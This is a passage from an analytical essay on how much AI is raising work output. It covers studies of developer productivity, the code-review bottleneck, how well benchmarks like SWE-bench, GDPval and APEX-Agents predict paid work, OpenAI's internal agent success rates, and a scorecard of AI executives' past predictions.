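| Share on which a human reviewer wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with colleagues' output in the same month, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain by April 2026. Their estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest isn't clearly distinguishable from zero. They regard the company as close to a best case.

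Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. The lag view predicts this, but three better Claude models also came out during the study. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of each release, then ran the same test on a made-up release dated August 2025. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the researchers can't tell from this data how much of the gain came from better models and how much from practice.

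Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company kept up mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and authors weren't unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures wouldn't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain.

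AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. So the delay depends on the task, how carefully a project checks its code, and who or what wrote it.

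The study also shows why AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how much work their customers get done. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of that money may have replaced spending on Cursor, a rival tool that the company was dropping, but the gap is still large.

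### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra coding led to usable software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers in the same year would have been misleading because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

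The estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Output after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

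The 180% rise in commits thus shrinks to 30% for releases. The economists explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If a stage produces *A* times as much and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises if it gets 1% more to work with, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further would require more human effort or AI that could also do the next stage.

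The formula holds human effort at each later stage fixed, but a developer who saves time writing code can spend it on testing or planning. Over time, that should weaken the bottleneck. Another possible explanation for the figures is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The number of new apps has grown on the Apple and Google app stores and in the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased. The economists can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them.

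The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be more valuable. Anthropic's customers described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated tasks people used to do by hand, according to Under30CEO.

### What Anthropic's customers reported

Those tools come from Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026. The company's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American firms that use Claude, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. They identified nearly 300 uses of AI and scored each on how much value the firm reported and how much the firm had to change to get that value.

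Under30CEO reports that the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, although Anthropic, in its own summary, says only that they "often" involved reorganising. Some of the most successful firms gave one person responsibility for a whole process instead of a single step. Firms that bought licences and left employees to work out how to use them usually saw modest gains.

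According to Inc. Russia, 55% of the uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% brought no clear benefit. That 19% consists of 6% that were held back by other steps in the process, 5% in which checking cancelled out the time saved, and 8% whose effect was uncertain.

These findings support the lag view, but the sample is biased towards it. All 58 firms were customers of the company that wrote the report. As TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* notes, firms that tried Claude and gave it up weren't included. Some of those firms may have left because the model couldn't do what they wanted, so the sample leaves out the people most likely to blame the technology. The firms that stayed had presumably found something the model did well, so the obstacles they still faced were more likely to come from the firm than from the model.

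The link between reorganisation and value could also arise because managers redesign a department only if the AI already looks promising there. And the scores come from what people said in interviews, not from the firms' accounts.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, many newspapers reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

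The 5% that succeeded had put a custom or task-specific AI tool into regular use, and users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week might not meet this demanding standard, and neither would a project still in the costly early phase of a J-curve.

Most of the organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot. In the report's figures, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had succeeded. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is unremarkable for new business software. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

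If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it also represents only two or three successes. Even if those organisations had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

In the first half of 2025, few of the organisations in a small, unrepresentative sample seem to have benefited noticeably from a custom AI tool. The figure doesn't show why. Challapally and his co-authors put much of the blame on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a firm's work, which is close to Patel's complaint about continual learning. But NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it stands to benefit from that diagnosis.

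### New firms, better models and the work left over

Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that six start-ups built around AI told Anthropic's economists they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it. That would be a much larger effect than any study of programmers has found. But this is also the thinnest evidence on new firms, because the start-ups were guessing how many people they would need without AI, and METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished. Comparing the start-ups' staff numbers with those of older rivals that serve similar customers would be a better test.

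The comparison within He's company is smaller but more solid. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The same managers, lawyers and purchasing department were responsible for both, so slow management can't easily explain the difference. Old systems seem to hold AI back, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. Still, a 44% increase in output is far from replacing a developer. New developers also find the old code hard at first, but they gradually learn it, which Patel says the models can't do.

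There is good evidence that better models help even when a firm doesn't reorganise. AI tools slowed down the developers METR studied at first, but were probably speeding them up about a year later. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed major model launches, and that autocomplete raised releases by 10% while agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%. Qubit adds that newer models made much of the AI software that Anthropic's customers bought from other suppliers outdated within months. People were also learning to use their tools over the same period, so none of this evidence isolates the effect of the model. A large company could isolate it by giving a randomly chosen half of its developers last year's model for six months.

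The remaining work is harder to interpret. In Inc. Russia's account of Anthropic's interviews, the volume of AI output people had to check came up 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, and expert review and testing 42 times. Regulation, which features heavily in arguments for slow adoption, came up only four times. Checking therefore seems to be the main burden.

Anthropic's own employees have the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

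Whether the person or the model causes such a delay depends on what the agent is waiting for. A more reliable model might wait just as long for someone to choose between two products, but agents wait for someone to check their work partly because models make mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025 Claude succeeded less often as tasks became more complex. Executives may still describe a shortage of reviewers as an organisational problem. That could help explain why, in a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*, 71% of executives at large companies blamed organisational readiness for AI's limited performance and only 11% blamed the technology.

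Some checking is unnecessary, though. One of Anthropic's customers planned to hire people to process applications and hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of that hiring. After automation, some applications needed only two minutes of a person's time, but staff kept spending more than ten on them. At that rate, a person gets through fewer than six an hour instead of 30, however good the model is.

People no longer review about a third of the code changes at He's company, which has gone furthest in testing how much checking it can do without. If serious defects remain rare over the next year or two, habit was a large part of what held the company back. If they start to accumulate, its reviewers were making up for something the models couldn't yet do.

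## Whether benchmark scores predict success at paid work

He's company accepts a third of its code changes without human review, which is safe only if automated checks catch what a reviewer would. METR tested such checks in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The benchmark in the title, SWE-bench Verified, gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and scores its fix with automated tests. METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review AI-written fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected about half.

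METR accounted for strict or inconsistent reviewing by having the maintainers also judge human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage because they got one attempt, whereas a programmer whose fix is rejected can read the comments and try again. The models were also from 2024 and 2025. But if the same proportion held, a score of 70% would mean that only about 35% of the fixes were good enough to use without changes.

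### What the tests leave out

Benchmark designers need tasks that a stranger can do with the materials supplied and a computer can mark. Many jobs contain little work of this kind. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, the goal changes halfway through, or people disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

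Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list in which METR acknowledges similar limits in its original time-horizon tasks. Because software scores every task, they tend to be less open-ended and to need less judgement. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require care with a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake heavily.

A low score on the benchmark is good evidence that a model can't do a job, because a model that fails at tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. A high score doesn't settle whether the model can do the job. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

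Even as a measure of tidy tasks, the time horizon is imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the set then had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The estimates depended heavily on which kinds of task happened to be common at a given length, so they were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

### Twenty steps in a row

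If each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Both assumptions greatly affect the success rate.

Suppose an agent checks its work after each step and retries the step once if it detects a mistake, with the same 95% chance of success. If it detects a share *c* of its mistakes, its chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95.

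| Share of its mistakes the agent notices | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A coding agent can run a program after each change and see whether it works. An agent that plans an advertising campaign may not learn that the second step was wrong until the client complains. Even if both make mistakes equally often, the coding agent could succeed much more often because it can find and fix them. Agents can usually check their own work on tasks that software can score, so scores on those tasks are likely to overstate how well a model would do on other work. *My picture of the present in AI* also finds that AIs can often complete difficult tasks when the results are easy and inexpensive to verify.

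Errors can also cluster. If an agent misreads the instructions for one job in 20, gets every step of that job wrong and makes no other mistakes, it is right on 95% of steps and completes 95% of its jobs. An employer would much prefer this agent to one that completes 36%, provided somebody notices the misread job. Retrying steps wouldn't fix that job, because the agent would still be following the wrong instructions.

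The success rate an employer needs matters as much as the length of the task. In spring 2026, the best public models had time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. Fitting the logistic formula for time horizons to those results gives about 9 minutes at 95% success and 44 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are extrapolations, and Marcus rightly complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there is no data at such levels. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* similarly finds that, for earlier models, requiring higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

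### Three tests built from paid work

Some researchers have built tests from work that people are paid to do. For OpenAI's test, *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The tasks would take an expert four to seven hours on average, according to Mollick's account of the test in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing). Models and experts both did the tasks, and other experts then compared the results without knowing which came from a model, spending about an hour on each comparison.

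*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests longer sequences of work. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which require an agent to find its way around realistic files and software. The tasks include reviewing contracts and valuing companies in spreadsheets, and most require a written answer, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026).

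*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The agents received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's work.

| Test | What counts as success | Best score at launch |
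|---|---|---|
| GDPval (autumn 2025) | An expert rates the model's work as good as or better than a professional's | Just under half |
| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | A reasonable client would accept the whole project | 2.5% |
| APEX-Agents (January 2026) | The work meets every one of the task's criteria | 24.0% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other and tested models of roughly the same generation, but the top score on GDPval was about twenty times higher. A GDPval task has clear instructions and requires a single piece of work, such as a report. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a dozen files that must fit together, often in formats that language models handle badly, such as 3D designs. So a model could nearly match experts at producing professional documents and still be almost useless as a replacement for a freelancer.

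The scoring rule explains some of the difference between GDPval and APEX-Agents. If passing a task requires meeting ten criteria, and an agent meets each of them 87% of the time, independently, it will pass only 25% of the tasks. A bank might still find the agent's work useful, although a valuation with one wrong assumption can be worthless. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) treats the two benchmarks as complementary, with GDPval testing the quality of finished work and APEX-Agents testing whether an agent can keep working across many files and programs.

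The scores published when these benchmarks launched are now a poor guide to what the best models can do. Models had reached about 70% on GDPval by the time OpenAI wrote about the capability overhang in 2026. Published APEX-Agents scores may not be directly comparable, because the software around the model and the amount of reasoning it does can both change the result.

A small rise in a score can make a large difference to an employer. Suppose an expert needs 5.5 hours to do a task and one hour to check an AI's attempt, and has to do the task from scratch if the attempt fails. Using the AI wastes time if its success rate is below 18%. At 24%, the average time per task is 5.2 hours, only slightly less than without the AI. At 70%, it falls to 2.65 hours, less than half the original time. So models could improve for years with little effect on revenue, then become worth buying quite suddenly.

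Checking may be harder in practice than this example assumes. When GDPval came out, models lost to experts mainly because they formatted work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly. A reviewer can see such faults quickly, but wrong numbers in a tidy spreadsheet take longer to find. Patwardhan and her colleagues also found that models did better with more context, which someone in an ordinary office would have to collect and write down.

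### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because nobody has to design the tasks. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its estimates of how often agents complete, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

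| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The models' success rate at one kind of programming in AI research is a third of their rate at monitoring a training run, even though AI research is supposed to suit them unusually well. An average benchmark score for "coding" or "research" would hide this difference.

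The monitoring figure may also overstate what agents can do. A person might spend four hours watching a training run but only ten minutes of that time thinking. Such a task is mostly waiting, which is easy for software, so completing it doesn't show that an agent can do four hours of difficult work.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March could come from researchers' choices about which tasks to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring and the code for running finished models, and the agents succeed more often at monitoring. If monitoring grows from 10% of these tasks to 40%, the overall success rate could rise from 30% to 47% even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

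There is some evidence of such a shift. In its September report, OpenAI found that agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January. The increases were notable in technical help and monitoring, the two types of task with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also handing over more long and high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a random sample of the tasks that researchers gave to agents in March and running every later model on it.

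The way OpenAI measures success adds uncertainty. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was unclear. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 37 clearly succeed, 43 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. A classifier can also miss mistakes that a researcher would find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

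Agents that fail this often can still be very useful. In a small internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. Researchers can start several agents at once and discard what doesn't work. Agents don't need to succeed unaided to be useful in this way, and the September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But a low rate of unaided success does count against the claim that these systems could replace the researchers.

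### Naam's sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration, argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates from OpenAI's data that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, he gets about nine minutes. Benchmark-based estimates, which convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

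Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures that the model didn't cause. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. This adjustment is reasonable because benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. If one real task in five is impossible, even a perfect model can complete at most 80% of them.

Applying the time-horizon formula to OpenAI's published rates shows roughly how much the adjustment matters. The calculation below places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that some share of the tasks was impossible for any model, and that this share was the same in March and October.

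| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The unadjusted result for October happens to match Naam's adjusted one, but he used a monthly series, while these estimates use only two rates for each month. They also extrapolate from a curve based on tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Still, every row supports his main point about the level, because even 44 minutes is far short of nine hours.

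Naam's claim about growth is less secure. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that uncertainty about the adjustment barely affects his conclusions. But in the table, a plausible change in the share of impossible tasks cuts the doubling time from 19 months to six. The growth rate also depends on the success rate chosen. With no adjustment, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months.

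### Whose minutes?

Some of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure a task's length. METR timed skilled people who knew the field but not the particular task (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). OpenAI's times are estimates for work inside the company. If those estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, the same task will look much shorter. An engineer might take 16 minutes to fix a fault in a program she wrote, while an equally good outsider might spend most of an afternoon finding the right file.

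Naam accepts that insiders could be as much as ten times faster than outsiders, but replies that his gaps are larger than that. A tenfold difference would turn his 16 minutes into 2 hours 40 minutes of an outsider's time, and shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. METR's sampling error and errors in converting index scores into hours could each explain much of the remaining gaps. So the benchmarks may not be badly wrong about what a model can do when it starts from the same position as a newcomer.

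Employers mostly pay insiders, though. A firm that wants to replace an experienced engineer has to compare the agent with the 16 minutes she needs for a task, not the afternoon a newcomer needs. Naam's figure is therefore more useful than METR's for explaining low revenue. The gap between insiders and outsiders is also close to what Patel means by learning on the job. If a model absorbed a company's code and habits as an employee does, it would close the gap without getting any better at solving unfamiliar problems.

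The researchers' choices about which work to give agents could make Naam's estimates too high or too low. People tend to give agents work they expect the agents to manage, and high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the September data. Agents would probably have a lower success rate across everything a researcher does.

### Level and growth

The rate at which models improve matters more than their present level for predicting when AGI will arrive. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a 33-fold overestimate of today's level makes a forecast about 20 months too early. A threefold overestimate makes it about seven months too early. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, so he relies on his evidence that real-world growth is slower.

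An error in the growth rate has a much larger effect. Suppose the target is 80% success on tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. If the trend in the bottom row of the table continued, it would reach that target in about four years, while the trend in the top row would take about 14. The rows differ only in whether one task in five was impossible or none was.

Neither figure is a forecast of AGI, because doing a month-long task with clear instructions is not the same as doing a job, and the growth rate may change. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, as METR believes, growth on messier work could speed up later, or the faster progress could remain limited to the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Seven months of one company's records, covering tasks that its own researchers selected, are not enough to tell which is happening.

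## What executives have predicted and how it turned out

OpenAI's executives can see many more of these records than the company publishes, and executives at other AI companies have similar data. If their past predictions have been accurate, their predictions could help outsiders with questions that can't be answered from public evidence.

Selective examples could easily make executives' record of predictions look good or bad, so the table below includes only statements that were made public before the predicted date and in which a senior person at an AI company named both an event and a date. A prediction is a hit if the event happened in time and a miss if it didn't, even if the speaker said "may", because otherwise a hedged prediction could never count as a miss. This selection rule doesn't remove all bias, since newspapers repeat bold predictions more often than cautious ones.

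| Speaker and date | Prediction | About | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | Use | End of 2025 | Hit, mainly in programming |
| The same | They may "materially change the output of companies" | Economic effect | End of 2025 | Miss for most companies |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Use | June to September 2025 | Miss |
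| The same | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | Use | March 2026 | Miss |
| The same | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | Capability | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could take up to half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% | Economic effect | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | Capability | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
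| The same | A more capable AI researcher | Capability | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, January 2026 | AGI could arrive this year | Capability | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, February 2026 | Most office tasks "will be fully automated" | Use | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, July 2026 | Meta's work on agents may bring benefits in three to six months | Economic effect | October 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet due |

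Altman made his first two predictions in his blog post *Reflections*. Amodei made his first three in an interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The two research goals are in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The other predictions come from TechRadar's *I think we're going to have a human-level performance on most*, Mint's *Microsoft AI Chief Mustafa Suleyman has a grim warning*, The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* and Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*.

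Altman was right that agents would join the workforce in 2025, at least in programming. They probably did not materially change what companies produced, though some software companies may have been exceptions. Executives surveyed by Yotzov's team around the end of that year put the average effect of all AI on productivity at 0.29% over three years.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the latest date he gave for AI writing 90%. Google has put its own share at 75%. Both companies build coding models and have strong reasons to use them, so the share among programmers in general is probably lower.

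Amodei's claim in early 2026 that models already wrote 90% of Anthropic's code is hard to reconcile with the company's later figure unless the two measure different things. Different definitions could also explain the five-point gap between Anthropic's and Google's figures. One company might count a line that a programmer accepted and then edited as AI-written, while another might not. The step from 80% to 90% is larger than it looks because it requires halving the share of code that people write.

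The share of code that AI writes is different from the share of programmers' work that it does, and Amodei made much the same point in his original answer. He said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other people's code and whether its design was secure.

| Hours needed for the same output | Without AI | AI writes 80% of the lines |
|---|---|---|
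| Writing code by hand | 16 | 3.2 |
| Instructing the agent and checking its code | 0 | 6.4 |
| Design, meetings and everything else | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 33.6 |

She can now do 19% more in a week. AI took over most of a task, but that task filled only 40% of her time, and using AI created some new work for her. The hours are invented, but 19% is within the 15–20% speed-up that Amodei estimated in early 2026.

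AI's share of the code can also rise without AI taking over any of a programmer's work. If she still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400 more, AI writes 80% of the code. With all three generations of AI tools, the developers Demirer and colleagues studied produced 17.3 times as many lines but only 1.3 times as many releases. If they had kept writing as many lines by hand as before, AI's share would have been 94%, above Amodei's target. OpenAI similarly warns about its own figures that the amount of code is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

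### The research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. But OpenAI had at least set the definition in advance. In March, six months before the deadline, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

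The objection to the measurements is stronger. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten could qualify. A rough extension of the time-horizon curve from the two groups of shorter tasks in OpenAI's October data suggests that agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks without help. That doesn't contradict the claim, because an intern works under direction, but few employers would be satisfied with a human intern who had the same record.

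OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug and fails to fix it adds a full day to the total. eWeek also points out that the figure is not the number of researchers agents could replace.

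### Entry-level jobs and office tasks

In May 2025, Amodei said his prediction about entry-level jobs would come true within one to five years, and he repeated that timeframe on American television in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. It is fair to count from the original date, which gives him until 2030, because restarting the count with every interview would keep moving the deadline.

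So far there is little sign of the unemployment he fears. The American rate was 4.2% in June 2026. A rise to 10%, the lower end of his range, would put roughly ten million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million. Mint cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which found that employers had attributed about 49,000 job cuts to AI in the first months of 2026. But counts of job cuts leave out young people who were never hired, so they would miss much of the effect on entry-level work.

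Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei. But McCrory forecasts only that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment for at least a year, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026). Both men could therefore be right, and they agree that young people in jobs exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired.

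They differ more over what the models can do. McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, thinks that AI's abilities are too uneven for it to take over any job completely, and that people still have to check and correct complex work. This is closer to Patel's explanation than to Amodei's account of capable models that spread slowly.

In February 2026, Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. A commentator at the University of Technology Sydney treated this as hype (UTS, 2026). AIChief reports that Suleyman qualified his prediction on a podcast in June, replying to such criticism with "I said 'tasks'" and explaining that he hadn't meant whole jobs.

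He is right about the word he used, but the distinction matters less than he implies. If AI fully automated tasks that take up 60% of each of ten lawyers' time, four lawyers could do the remaining work unless clients wanted more of it. He also seems to have retreated on the tasks themselves. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* reports that he now describes smaller office duties as becoming increasingly automated, which is well short of most professional tasks. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Altman had said in May that he had expected AI to have affected entry-level office jobs more by then.

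### Nadella's growth test

Nadella proposed a test but gave no date, so he isn't in the table. In Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, he called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He argued that if AI is another Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth, and the industries that use AI should benefit most.

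Nadella also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. Whether growth meets his standard could depend on which number is used. Growth at the top of Moll and Imas's 4–5% baseline would meet his standard for rich countries but fall far below 10%. The American economy is growing too slowly to meet either.

Passing the test would be much stronger evidence than failing it. World growth has never stayed near 10%, so if it did, something like AGI would be a good explanation. Ordinary growth is weak evidence against AGI if firms are slow to use AI, as Nadella expected them to be. When Patel asked how quickly firms would deploy working agents, Nadella said the real issue would be changing how firms operate. He recalled that before computers, multinational companies made forecasts by sending faxes and memos between offices. Spreadsheets and email helped only once companies changed that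 process.

Patel pointed out that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella answered that supply has to bear some relation to demand, and that he checked this by watching the revenue from running models. He proposed 10% growth as a standard for other people's claims, but he didn't invest as though he expected it soon.

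Microsoft also had an interest in the answer, because the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI was still in force. A test that OpenAI couldn't declare itself to have passed suited Microsoft. That may help explain why he was so dismissive of the alternative, but it isn't a reason to reject the test.

### Capability and economic effect

Only five of the predictions in the table have come due. The one about capability came true by OpenAI's own account, the one about economic effect mostly failed, and of the three about use, one came true and two did not. Five predictions are too few to prove anything, but the pattern matches that of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, whose predictions were much more accurate about the technology than about its social effects.

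This pattern is to be expected, because an economic prediction requires both that models gain a capability and that firms use it. If there is a 70% chance that a model will be able to do a job by some date, and a 50% chance that firms will quickly use it if it can, the chance that the job changes by then is 35%.

Part of the difference may come from who judges the predictions. Government statisticians measure unemployment, but OpenAI decided for itself whether it had built an intern. Capability predictions would therefore look more accurate even if executives were equally good at both kinds of prediction.

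Capability predictions also go wrong. On 2 July 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that agents hadn't progressed as quickly as he had expected, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected*. He had reorganised the company around AI and planned to spend as much as $145 billion on infrastructure that year. He also admitted that the reorganisation had been messier than it should have been. Free Press Journal describes his remark about agents as referring to Meta's own push into them. If so, it may be better evidence about Meta than about the technology.

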